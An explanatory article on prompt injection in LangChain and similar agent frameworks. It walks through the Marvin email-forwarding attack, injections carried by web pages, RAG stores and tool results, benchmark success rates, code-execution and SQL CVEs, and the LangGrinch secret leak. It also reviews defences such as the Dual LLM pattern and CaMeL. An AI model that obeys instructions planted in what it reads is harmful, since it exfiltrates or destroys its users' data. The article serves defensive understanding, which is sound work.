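# Prompt injection and the security of LangChain and similar agent frameworks

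## How text in an email or document can take over an agent

Prompt injection is an attack on software that passes text to a language model. The attacker plants instructions in that text, and the model follows them as though they came from the software's owner. If the software only displays the model's answer, the result may just be a silly answer. If it can also send email, query a database or run code, the attacker can use it to do those things.

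A language model is a program that reads text and writes a continuation, which its makers train to serve as a reply. On its own it can only write. A tool is a function that the model can ask the surrounding program to run, such as a web search, a database query or a call that sends an email. An agent is a program in which the model repeatedly chooses an action and sees the result until it has finished the task. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) contrasts agents with a bare model, which takes one input and returns one output, so a filter on the input and another on the output cover it. An agent keeps reading new material as it works, and it acts on what it reads.

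An agent framework is a software library that supplies the loop, tool connections and data handling, which are much the same in every agent. LangChain is one of the best known. The company behind it also offers LangGraph, a runtime for agent loops, and Deep Agents, a ready-made agent with files, subagents (helpers that take over part of a task) and optional command-line access.

### The agent loop

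The loop starts when the framework assembles the context window, the single sequence of text that the model reads before each reply. It holds the developer's instructions, a description of each available tool and the user's request. The model then writes a tool call, a short structured block of text that names a tool and gives its arguments. The framework, rather than the model, runs the matching function, using whatever credentials (passwords, keys or tokens) the developer has supplied. It adds the result to the context window, and the model either writes another call or answers the user.

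Researchers call this pattern ReAct because it interleaves reasoning with action. LangGraph implements it as a graph with a cap on the number of steps, as Rashidi (2026) explains in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*. The step that matters most for security is when the framework adds the result to the same sequence that holds the developer's instructions. Everything the agent learns about the world during a task enters this way.

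### Where the name comes from

Simon Willison, an independent software developer, proposed the name "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022. The day before, Riley Goodside had published a series of attacks on GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. Goodside's prompt asked for a translation from English to French, but the text to translate contained an instruction to disregard the request and print a taunt, and GPT-3 printed it. Goodside then added a long warning to the prompt that the text might contain tricks and that the model must not follow them, but GPT-3 printed the taunt again.

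Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, took the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, a careless program inserts a visitor's entry directly into a database command, so a visitor can type a command of their own and have it run. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never reads the data as a command. Willison hoped for something similar in language models, with one slot for instructions and another for the material to work on. By April 2023 he had added a note to the post saying that this looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to build on the current architecture.

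People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, but Willison (2024) distinguishes them. In a jailbreak, the user talks the model into something its makers trained it to refuse. Prompt injection needs an application that mixes trusted and untrusted text, and its usual victim is the application's own user. In a later essay, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison complains that many people now take the term to mean any trick played on a chatbot. Usage remains unsettled, and some researchers count a jailbreak as injection when the user's message imitates a more trusted source. The distinction matters because a developer who thinks the worst outcome is an embarrassing reply will not look for an attack that steals a customer's mail.

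### Why the model cannot keep instructions and data apart

Model makers try to mark the boundary between instructions and data by wrapping each part of the context window in a role label (system, user, tool and so on) and training the model to obey the user but treat tool results only as information. However, the labels are more text in the same sequence, and only the model's training enforces them.

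Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much a role label affects which role a model internally assigns to a text. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in five different role labels and trained a simple classifier to recover the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then applied it to real user messages that they had relabelled as tool output. Across four open models, the classifier still gave "user" an average probability of 76% to 88%, and "tool" never more than 20%, because the models were inferring who was speaking from how the text sounded.

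That confusion also predicted whether attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, Ye and colleagues kept the command constant and varied the text around it. The success rate rose from 2% where the command registered least strongly as user text to 70% where it registered most strongly. The models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest systems. Still, it suggests that a model might resist an attack for two different reasons. It may correctly identify the text as coming from a web page, so that the wording hardly matters. Or it may have learned in training that requests for password files are suspicious, so that a request resembling routine office work could still succeed. Ye and colleagues think today's models resist mostly for the second reason.

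### Marvin and the password resets

The standard illustration comes from a webinar that LangChain organised in May 2023, hosted by its co-founder Harrison Chase. Willison (2023), in *Prompt injection explained, with video, slides, and a transcript*, imagined an assistant called Marvin that can read, search, send and delete its owner's email. A stranger sends the owner an email whose text is addressed to Marvin. It asks Marvin to find emails about password resets, forward them to an outside address, and then delete both the forwarded copies and the request. An attacker can ask a shop or a bank to reset the victim's password, and can often use the resulting email to take over the account.

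Suppose the owner has asked only for a summary of new mail. In a standard agent loop the attack would unfold like this:

| Turn | New text the model sees | What the model emits | What the framework does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developer's instructions, tool descriptions, the owner's request | A call to read the newest message | Fetches the message with the owner's credentials and adds it to the context |
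| 2 | The stranger's email | A call to search for password resets | Searches the mailbox and adds the matches |
| 3 | The owner's private messages | A call to forward them to the outside address | Sends them from the owner's account |
| 4 | Confirmation that the messages went out | Calls to delete the copies and the stranger's email | Deletes them |
| 5 | Confirmation of the deletions | A summary of the remaining mail | Shows the summary to the owner |

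The takeover happens at the second turn, when the stranger's email is in the context window below the owner's request and reads like a request itself. If the model treats it as one, the steps in the right-hand column follow without any malfunction. Marvin's developer wanted it to search, forward and delete, every call is well formed, and the credentials are genuine. The framework has no record of whose request led to a given call, because the model produces every call in the same format. An ordinary mail program with the same permissions would only have displayed the message.

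Marvin was hypothetical, but the developer Justin Alvey had already built a working prototype with a similar design, a voice assistant that searched his email and sent replies. Willison (2023) had discussed it a few weeks earlier in *Prompt injection*, where he argued that the harm from an injection depends on what the application can do. For example, tricking a translation program into talking like a pirate does no harm.

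### Web pages, documents and tool results

Goodside's attack was direct because the attacker typed the instructions into the application. Marvin's case is indirect prompt injection, where the instructions are in material that the agent fetches. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) named this kind of attack and gave the first systematic account of it.

Greshake's team sorted the attacks by how the text reaches the model. An attacker can put it where a search will find it, such as a web page or a public code repository, or email it to a mailbox that a model processes. An attacker can also trick users into pasting it in themselves. The text can be hidden from human readers. The team put instructions in the hidden comments of a web page and opened the page beside Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read the page the user was viewing. The assistant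 then tried to get the user's real name and pass it on through a link. Bing Chat blocked some instructions when a user typed them but let them through when they came from the page.

For other tests, the team built mock applications, some of them on LangChain, with tools for searching, fetching pages, reading and sending email, and storing notes. In one, a poisoned email led the assistant to read the address book and send the same instructions to the contacts, as a computer worm would. In another, the assistant saved part of the attack in its long-term memory. After the researchers reset it, it behaved normally until the user asked it to recall the last conversation, which restarted the attack. These demonstrations used prepared content and showed that the attacks were possible, but the researchers reported no success rates. Attacks on a code-completion tool worked much less well when the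 researchers embedded them in larger programs.

Attackers can also use a company's document store. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an application fetches passages relevant to a question and adds them to the context window before the model answers. Anyone who can get a document into the store can therefore place text in the context window, provided the passage resembles something users will ask about. Tool results come from an even wider range of sources, and a calendar entry, product review, file name or error message may contain text written by an outsider.

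The planted text doesn't have to ask for anything that looks like a crime. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a seller could only add instructions to its own listing. The instructions told the assistant to favour the listing, connect it with whatever the assistant knew about the user, and offer help with the next steps. The seller never saw the user's data, and the facts in the listing stayed true. With GPT-5 as the assistant, users became more likely to approve the seller's product in all three test environments, by an average of 34 to 77 percentage points. Another language model played each user, so the size of the effect on real people is unknown. But an owner has little reason to suspect an assistant that recommends a genuine product for plausible reasons.

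### How often the attacks succeed

*InjecAgent* (2024), the early reference benchmark by Zhan and colleagues, has 1,054 test cases. GPT-4, running in a ReAct loop, followed the injected instructions in 24% of them. The benchmark always put the attack in the first tool result and phrased it in one style.

In May 2026 Rashidi varied both. The test agent ran on LangGraph with a small model, GPT-4o-mini, and had 20 office tasks involving calendars, email, files, permissions and deletions. Each task had a natural sequence of three tools. Rashidi attached an instruction to the first, second, third, fourth or fifth tool result, and counted an attack as successful only if the attacker's target, such as an email address, appeared in the arguments of a real action. Each row below covers 20 runs.

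| Tool result carrying the attack | Agent followed it | Agent reached it but did not follow it | Agent finished before reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Second | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Third | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| Fourth | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Fifth | 0 | 1 | 19 |

The success rate falls from 60% to zero as the planted text moves to later tool results, mostly because the agent had usually finished before reaching it. No task needed a fourth or fifth tool. Among the runs that did reach the text, the agent obeyed it in 12 of 18 at the first position and in 6 of 14 at the second and third combined. These samples are too small to show whether position itself matters. Rashidi concludes that cleaning only the first tool result would have stopped 67% of the successful attacks. That holds for short tasks like these, but a coding agent that reads forty files gives a late attack far more chances.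 Changing the limit on the agent's turns made almost no difference, again because the tasks were short.

Phrasing seemed to matter more, though the evidence is thin. With the attack in the first result, a plain request succeeded in 5 of 20 runs, official-sounding orders in 12, an appeal to the user's benefit in 11, and text that assigned the agent a new role in 15. None of the other three styles had a statistically significant difference from the official-sounding orders. The plain request came close (p = 0.054), and Rashidi estimates that about 28 runs per style would have been enough to test that difference properly.

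A second small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, never followed an injected instruction at any position, partly because it did not always read one. When the attack was in the first tool result, Haiku called no tool in 9 of the 20 runs, so it never saw the injected text. It resisted the attack in the other 11. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a model that obeyed one attack in five would still resist all 11 about 9% of the time.

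Attack success rates vary widely in larger, more recent tests. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models long command-line tasks and hid attacks in files, file names, settings and program output. The mean success rate was 19.6% when a language model judged the runs and 15.4% by automatic checks. Rates for individual models, as judged by the language model, ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. Models that took more steps on the clean version of a task tended to fall for attacks more often (a correlation of about 0.5), which fits the idea that longer work means more exposure. But the link disappeared within any one model, so length alone cannot explain the results.

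An attack's success also depends on what it asks the model to do. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models that write compliance documents from supplied files. Attacks succeeded 55.8% of the time against GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and 10.7% of the time against the much newer Claude Sonnet 5. Against GPT-4o, attempts to override its instructions worked in 30% of trials, while attempts to make it falsify content worked in every trial. This difference roughly fits Ye and colleagues' suspicion that models learn to recognise attacks by how they look, since a false figure in a report looks like any other figure.

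Most of these tests use attacks written in advance, but a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan let people make repeated attempts. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 entrants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models of late 2025. To score, an attack generally had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Entrants could see the conversation they were attacking and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound on what a single-turn attack would achieve. However, the count of attempts includes every exploratory try, which lowers the rates. Successes against every model kept accumulating at a roughly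 steady pace, and by the end attacks had succeeded against even Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios. Gray Swan has rerun the contest several times since, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

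## How LangChain components turned injected text into code, queries and leaked secrets

An attacker who gets a model to follow planted text controls only the model's output, so the damage depends on the code that receives it. Some early LangChain components passed that output straight to a Python interpreter, a web request or a database, and in 2023 a security team at the chipmaker NVIDIA exploited three of them this way.

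### Running whatever the model wrote

The three components were chains, which run a fixed sequence of steps around a model and, unlike agents, can't choose the next step. NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* traces all three flaws to the same design. The chain puts the user's text into a prompt template and sends it to the model. It then treats the reply as a command, runs it on an outside service, and formats the result, so anyone who can steer the model's reply can choose the command.

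The most serious case was llm_math, which answered mathematical questions by having the model write a short program:

1. The user asks a question in words, such as the sum of the first six Fibonacci numbers.
2. The chain places the question in a template that asks for Python code to solve it.
3. The model writes the code.
4. The chain extracts the code and hands it to an evaluation engine with full access to a Python interpreter.
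5. The chain returns the result to the user.

A trust boundary is the point at which a program has to start checking what it receives. In llm_math, that point was between steps 3 and 4, but the chain checked nothing there. The design relied instead on the template at step 2 to make the model treat any user input as a maths problem and write only maths code. The template was only more text in the prompt, so it couldn't guarantee this. When NVIDIA's team told the model to repeat code they supplied, it did, and the interpreter ran the code.

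The demonstration only displayed a file's contents, but almost any other Python program would have run too. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists the flaw as CVE-2023-29374, with a severity score (CVSS) of 9.8 out of 10. In this test the user was the attacker, but a stranger could exploit the same flaw through a web page if an agent read the page and then wrote the question.

APIChain let people query a web service in plain language by having the model write the URL to fetch. NVIDIA's team got it to fetch a different URL (CVE-2023-32786). This type of attack, called server-side request forgery, matters because the application's own server makes the request and can often reach internal systems that outsiders cannot. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) built a test application with a flaw of this type and tried five attack scenarios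 on seven models. Success varied substantially between models, so switching models could reduce the number of successful attacks without fixing the flaw in the application.

SQLDatabaseChain, the last of the three, turned questions into SQL database queries, and the team got it to run their own queries (CVE-2023-32785).

LangChain was slow to deal with these reports. An outside contributor described the llm_math flaw on the project's public issue tracker on 30 January 2023, and two more reports followed on 13 and 17 February. There was still no mitigation when NVIDIA requested a CVE at the end of March. Version 0.0.141 blocked the exploit NVIDIA had found. NVIDIA reported the other two flaws on 20 April, and both still appeared to be exploitable in version 0.0.193.

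### The move to langchain_experimental

On 31 July, LangChain (2023) announced that it had moved every component with a CVE into a separate package, langchain_experimental. The library had begun as a place to try out risky ideas, and the company now wanted a more robust core while it kept experimenting elsewhere. LangChain also noted that a model can produce dangerous output by mistake, without any attacker.

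After the move, the main package no longer included these chains, and developers who wanted them had to install another package with a warning in its name. But moving the code did not make it safer, and older versions of LangChain still contained it. Developers who needed a chatbot that could query a database had to add the missing checks themselves.

NVIDIA advised them to treat all model output as though it came from whoever had managed to get text into the prompt, and to run each later call with the lowest privileges that any of those people held. Under that rule, Marvin, the imaginary email assistant, could not search its owner's mailbox after reading a stranger's message. This would prevent the password-reset attack, but it would also leave Marvin of little use as an assistant.

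### Attacks through the database

Many developers kept using the database components. Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, a team in Lisbon, later searched GitHub and found 559 projects that mentioned SQLDatabaseChain and 454 that mentioned its agent counterpart. Their paper, *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, examines what an attacker could do with these components. They released a first version in 2023 and published the final one at a software engineering conference in 2025.

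Researchers built a mock job marketplace on LangChain. Its chatbot answered questions using two database tables, one of job adverts and one of users' names, email addresses and phone numbers. The database connection allowed every kind of SQL statement. They tested a chain, which runs one query per question, and an agent, which can run several. Each figure below comes from 20 runs with GPT-3.5.

| Attack | Where the attacker puts the text | Chain | Agent | Defence that stopped it |
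|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table | Chat | 100% | 100% | Query checking |
| Change records | Chat | 100% | 100% | Query checking |
| Copy out the users table | Chat | 100% | 100% | Query rewriting or preloading |
| Delete a table although the prompt forbids changes | Chat | 100% | 100% | Query checking |
| Read another user's data although the prompt forbids it | Chat | 100% | 100% | Query rewriting or preloading |
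| Falsify answers to other users | Stored job advert | 100% | 60% | Guard model |
| Replace a victim's email address and hide the change | Stored record | Not possible | 100% | Query checking or guard model |

The first three attacks only made requests that LangChain's default prompt did not forbid. Pedro and colleagues then added prohibitions to the prompt. A crude command to ignore them failed, but giving the model a new role or claiming to be the other user bypassed them every time.

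The stored attacks are indirect injections. The attacker enters text in an ordinary web form, for example as a job description, and it stays in the database until someone else's question retrieves it. In the email attack, the agent runs a query that replaces the victim's email address with the attacker's, which lets the attacker take over the account through a password reset. The agent then runs a second query to answer the victim's original question, so the victim notices nothing.

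The team tried seven models in all, including GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. Two were too unreliable to run the agent, but every attack the team could test on the others worked at least in part. With PaLM 2 and Llama 2, the email attack changed the address, but the agent then revealed the attack in its answer or got stuck in a loop. GPT-4 was the most resistant and required more elaborate prompts. All of these models are now several generations old and newer ones resist injection better, so the success rates are a poor guide to current systems, although the routes into the database are the same.

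Two hired security analysts then spent up to three hours attacking each of five open-source applications, some built on LangChain and one on LlamaIndex, a competing framework with very similar database code. They succeeded in 22 of the 23 combinations of application, model and attack that the team counted as applicable. The application dataherald was protected from attacks that alter data because its own code blocked any query that would write to the database.

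### Four defences and their costs

Sending the command and the data separately, the usual remedy for SQL injection, does not help here, because the model writes the whole command. Pedro and colleagues instead extended LangChain with four defences:

- **Query checking** rejects any statement that would alter the database. It took 0.7 milliseconds on average.
- **Query rewriting** narrows each query to the rows the current user may see, and took 1.87 milliseconds.
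- **Preloading** puts the user's own data in the prompt, so that the model has less need to query the database. This lengthens the prompt, and so costs more per question.
- **A guard model** reads the query results first and flags suspected injections before they reach the chatbot's model.

The guard needs the most computation of the defences and is the least certain to work. Its best version, running on GPT-3.5, caught all 60 stored attacks in the analysts' test set and raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results. Given only the query results, without the user's question, it caught 55%. Rebuff, a general-purpose injection detector, caught 78% with the same model. On a larger set of 1,120 attacks, which included variants written by a model, the guard caught 99.55%, missing about five. Adding a small, fast classifier in front of it cut the total running time on the 60 attacks from 147 seconds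 to 64.

These results are good, but none of the attacks was designed to fool the guard, and Pedro and colleagues accept that a targeted attack might get past it. The query checker doesn't have this weakness, provided its parser is sound, because it checks what the query would do, regardless of how the attacker got the model to write it.

The 2023 version of *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* listed restricted database permissions as a defense instead of query checking. The team still recommends restricting permissions, but later left this out of its extensions because a developer has to do it in the database, outside LangChain.

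### LangGrinch

All of the 2023 flaws were in optional components. In December 2025 the security researcher Yarden Porat reported a flaw in langchain-core, the framework's central package. It was assigned CVE-2025-68664 and became known as LangGrinch. Cyata (2025), the company Porat worked with, published an account of the flaw.

The flaw concerns serialisation, which converts an object in a running program, such as a chat message, into plain data that the program can store or send. Deserialisation rebuilds the object. LangChain marks its own serialised objects with a reserved key, "lc". Ordinary data might contain the same key, so the functions that save data have to label such cases as ordinary, but LangChain's dumps() and dumpd() did not. Porat had been looking for mistakes in the loading code and took a while to notice that the problem was a missing step in the saving code.

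An attack can begin with text in a prompt or a retrieved document that leads the model to produce a small data structure containing the "lc" key. The structure ends up in additional_kwargs or response_metadata, which are side fields that accompany the model's reply. LangChain saves the reply while streaming or logging it and later loads it again. On loading, it finds the "lc" key and wrongly treats the structure as one of its own objects. If the structure describes a secret, LangChain fills in the value of the environment variable named in the structure. Environment variables are settings that the operating system passes to a program, and developers commonly keep passwords and access keys in them.

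The secret may then appear in something the attacker can read, such as a message history. Porat also found a class on LangChain's approved list that sends a web request as soon as the framework creates an instance of it, which would let an attacker collect the secret without seeing any reply. Neither route requires the model to call a tool, so having a person approve tool calls would not prevent the leak.

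LangChain's advisory, which GCVE's *GHSA-C67J-W6G6-Q2CM* (2025) reproduces, lists 12 affected flows:

| Purpose | Affected flows |
|---|---|
| Streaming and logs | astream_events() version 1; Runnable.astream_log() |
| Saving and loading data directly | dumps() or dumpd() on untrusted data, followed by load() or loads(); load() or loads() on untrusted data |
| Conversation memory | RunnableWithMessageHistory |
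| Document storage | InMemoryVectorStore.load(); create_lc_store or create_kv_docstore; MultiVectorRetriever with byte stores |
| Caches | langchain-community caches |
| Shared components | hub.pull, which downloads from the LangChain Hub |
| Evaluation and recorded runs | StringRunEvaluatorChain; LangSmithRunChatLoader |

Most of these flows are dangerous only when they handle untrusted data, which includes model output. A developer could easily assume that data the application had saved itself was safe to load. The advisory names model output shaped by prompt injection as the most common attack route. Neither the advisory nor Cyata gives a success rate, so it is unknown how likely a given model is to produce the right structure in the right field.

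LangChain released the fix on 23 December in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 of langchain-core. The saving functions now escape the reserved key. The company also changed the loader's defaults. The secrets_from_env setting, which lets the loader read environment variables, is now off instead of on. The loader now accepts a narrower list of classes and blocks a template format that can run Python code. Porat received a $4,000 bounty, while LangChain's previous highest was $125.

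The severity score of 9.3 comes from GitHub. The US government's record, NVD's *CVE-2025-68664*, also includes an assessment by the standards agency NIST, which did not count the damage as spreading beyond the vulnerable component. That would lower the score to 8.2.

Even after the December fix, some older LangChain code permitted too many classes when loading serialised data, according to Debian's *CVE-2026-44843*. An attacker who could supply that data could therefore make the framework create objects with settings the attacker chose. Versions 0.3.85 and 1.3.3 fixed this.

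### The flaws publicised in March 2026

LangGrinch was in the news again on 26 March 2026, when *LangDrained* (Tokarev, 2026) presented it and two other flaws as three routes to a company's data. The other two do not involve prompt injection.

| Flaw | What the attacker must control | Is prompt injection a route? | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68664 (LangGrinch) | Data that LangChain saves and reloads | Yes | langchain-core 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 |
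| CVE-2026-34070 | A prompt configuration that the application loads | No | langchain-core 1.2.22 |
| CVE-2025-67644 | The name of a filter for searching saved agent states | No | langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite 3.0.1 |

Attackers can exploit CVE-2026-34070 and CVE-2025-67644 without misleading a language model. The first is a path traversal flaw. A prompt configuration can refer to other files, and LangChain opened any path it listed, including paths to credential files elsewhere on the server. The second is conventional SQL injection in a LangGraph component that stores an agent's progress. The component handled filter values safely but pasted filter names directly into the query.

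In June, *From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026) showed that the LangGraph flaw was worse than it first looked, because an attacker could combine it with an unsafe loading function (CVE-2026-28277) to run commands on the server. The attack works only against teams that host LangGraph themselves, use the SQLite storage option and let users set the search filter. A similar injection flaw affected the Redis option. LangChain's own hosted service uses a different database and was not vulnerable.

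A team running LangChain can check for exposure to the path traversal and SQL flaws by looking for places where the application accepts configurations or filters from users. That check would not rule out LangGrinch, which could affect an application that accepted only text from outsiders.

### What a patch can fix

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian argue that in attacks like these, the model usually carries the attacker's influence to a component that trusts its output, rather than creating the vulnerability itself. Programmers can fix that component, and the fix works however persuasive the attacker's text is. No developer wanted a chat reply to expose an environment variable, so LangChain could remove that possibility for nearly everyone.

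Marvin's case is different because its owner sometimes wants email forwarded, so LangChain's maintainers have nothing to correct. After the security company Quarkslab got a customer's LangChain assistant to disclose internal data, El Yadini (2026) likewise concluded in *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* that the framework was not at fault.

Query checking stopped the email attack on the job marketplace because its chatbot had no reason to change the database. Suppose the developer later lets users update their contact details by chat. The checker must then allow some changes. The obvious safeguard, restricting each user to their own record, would not stop the attack. The planted text takes effect when the victim asks a question, so the query runs in the victim's session and changes the victim's own record.

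## The case against giving models tools and private data, and the replies

Willison argued at the LangChain webinar on 2 May 2023 that developers should refuse to build some of the applications people wanted. Nobody had a reliable defence against prompt injection, and an assistant like Marvin could do too much damage without one.

Willison began with the fixes that developers usually proposed. One was to add a warning to the prompt, which had already failed in Goodside's test on GPT-3. Willison called this "prompt begging" and thought it a waste of time, because the attacker also writes part of the prompt and can claim that the user has changed their mind. Other developers wanted a second model to look for attacks in the incoming text, or for signs of one in the output. Willison objected that such filters could not be relied on to catch every attack. A good one might catch 99% of the attacks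 its makers had never seen, but attackers would keep trying until they found the ones it missed. In application security, he said, "99% is a failing grade", and no database would be safe if the standard defence against SQL injection worked only 99% of the time.

Harrison Chase, the host, asked where developers should draw the line, and whether even a simple chatbot needed protection. Willison didn't say where to draw it, but answered that a chatbot can do harm even if it can't send or delete anything. A web page could turn it into a malicious therapist that urges a user towards self-harm. If it can read company documents, an attacker can make it put private data in a link's URL, which leaks the data when the user clicks.

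### What a 1% failure rate means

Suppose each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is then 1 - 0.99^n, which is about 10% for ten attempts, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500.

Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure can be higher or lower. An attacker who learns from each failure becomes more likely to succeed. A filter that "catches 99%" may miss the same one text in a hundred every time, so an attacker who finds that text can reuse it without being blocked. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it.

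Repeated attacks succeed less often than the average success rate suggests when some targets are more vulnerable than others. If attacks never work on half of all targets and work 2% of the time on the other half, the average is still 1%, but 100 attempts on a random target have only a 43% chance of success. Gray Swan's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 show a similar pattern. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100.

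Defenders can also limit the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, allowing ten attempts instead of a hundred cuts the risk from 63% to about 10%. If the defender notices one failed attempt in ten and then permanently blocks the attacker, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is about 9%. But this only works if the defender can recognise the attacker, who may write from a new address each time.

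Willison's grade is therefore fair where attacks take little effort and a single success does serious harm, as with an email assistant. It is too harsh for an application that few outsiders can reach and whose mistakes are easy to undo.

### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025 Willison offered a test that developers and users could apply to their own agents. An attacker can steal data from an agent that can see private information, reads text from untrusted sources and has some means of external communication. Willison called this combination the lethal trifecta.

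Removing any one of the three elements blocks the theft, regardless of how well the model resists injected instructions. Without private data, there is nothing to steal, and without untrusted content, the attacker's instructions never reach the model. Without external communication, the model may still follow those instructions and collect the data, but it can't send the data to the attacker.

External communication is easy to overlook because an agent can send data out without an email tool. It can make a web request, provide a link that the user clicks, or include an image that the application loads from an outside address. Willison listed more than a dozen products in which this kind of data theft had worked, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in June 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by blocking the way data could be sent out.

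Vendors can't do this for people who combine tools themselves. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to agents, encourages such combinations. GitHub's own MCP server had all three ingredients because it could read public issues written by strangers, access private code repositories and publish what it found in a pull request (a proposed change to the code).

Willison (2025) acknowledged in *New prompt injection papers* that the test covers only data theft. An agent with no outside connection can still delete its owner's files or give false answers, as the chatbot on the mock job marketplace did after reading a poisoned advert.

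In 2023, after exploiting the three LangChain chains, NVIDIA's security team had given developers broader advice, which was to avoid connecting models to outside services wherever reasonably possible. Following this advice would prevent many deletions as well as thefts, but it would also rule out assistants like Marvin.

### Limiting what injected text can affect

Willison did not want to give up on assistants altogether. A week before the webinar, Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models. The privileged model has the tools but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them. To summarise an email, they would work like this:

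1. The user asks for a summary of the latest email, and the controller passes the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email and store it as VAR1.
3. The controller fetches the email but shows the privileged model only the name VAR1.
4. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1, and the controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model.
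5. The quarantined model writes a summary, which the controller stores as VAR2.
6. The privileged model tells the controller to display VAR2 to the user.

Instructions hidden in the email can corrupt the summary, but they never reach the privileged model, which has the tools. That model receives the quarantined model's output only if the controller can check it, for example when the output must be one of a fixed set of categories.

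Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model removes its protection. The quarantined model's output might also persuade the user to copy private data into an attacker's website.

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains another gap, which researchers at Google DeepMind found later. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, so text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then follows its original plan and sends the document to that address.

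DeepMind's system, CaMeL, has the privileged model write its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks the values against a security policy. In Bob's case, the policy could allow the email only if the address is on a trusted list, and otherwise require the user's approval.

Willison considered this the first credible defence that didn't just add more AI. But someone has to write and maintain the policies, and users who get too many approval requests may start accepting all of them.

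CaMeL also makes agents less useful, especially with weak models. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that in tests with the small GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 30% of ordinary tasks, less than half the rate without a defence. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in teams of agents doing professional tasks. CaMeL reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

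The same team found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when agents work together, even if each one runs CaMeL. In their demonstration, a coordinating agent got job applicants' details from a database agent, used a quarantined model to summarise them, and asked a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague. The database contained a planted instruction, which didn't affect the first two agents because it never reached their planning models. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the data to an outsider.

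Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending untrusted values between agents through a separate channel. Across 949 attack cases per model, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL independently, and 0% with the separate channel. LangChain's Deep Agents also delegates work to subagents, so a developer who added this kind of protection would have to cover the messages between agents.

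*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general principle behind these designs: once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six ways to achieve this, at least in part.

| Pattern | Restriction | Cost or remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from fixed actions and never sees the results | Loses much of the model's flexibility |
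| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | The data can still change what those calls contain |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a limited answer, such as yes or no | Suits only tasks that divide this way, and a document can still get itself misclassified |
| Dual model | The model with tools never reads untrusted text | The quarantined model's output may be false |
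| Code then execute | The model writes a program in advance, as in CaMeL | The data can still change the text of a planned email |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Covers only injections in the user's message |

Planning in advance would stop the password-reset attack on Marvin, because a plan for summarizing new mail contains no step for forwarding anything. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also consider an owner who tells the assistant to reply to an email with whatever information the sender wants. That plan has to include searching the mailbox and sending the results, and the sender's message influences what the assistant looks for. A hidden instruction could make the assistant add confidential material to the reply, encoded in characters the owner can't see.

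Strict formats have limits too. In one of the paper's designs, a coding agent sees outside documentation only as a formal list of functions, with names of up to 30 characters. In a review of the paper, Willison (2025) wondered whether an attacker could fit a dangerous instruction into a name that short.

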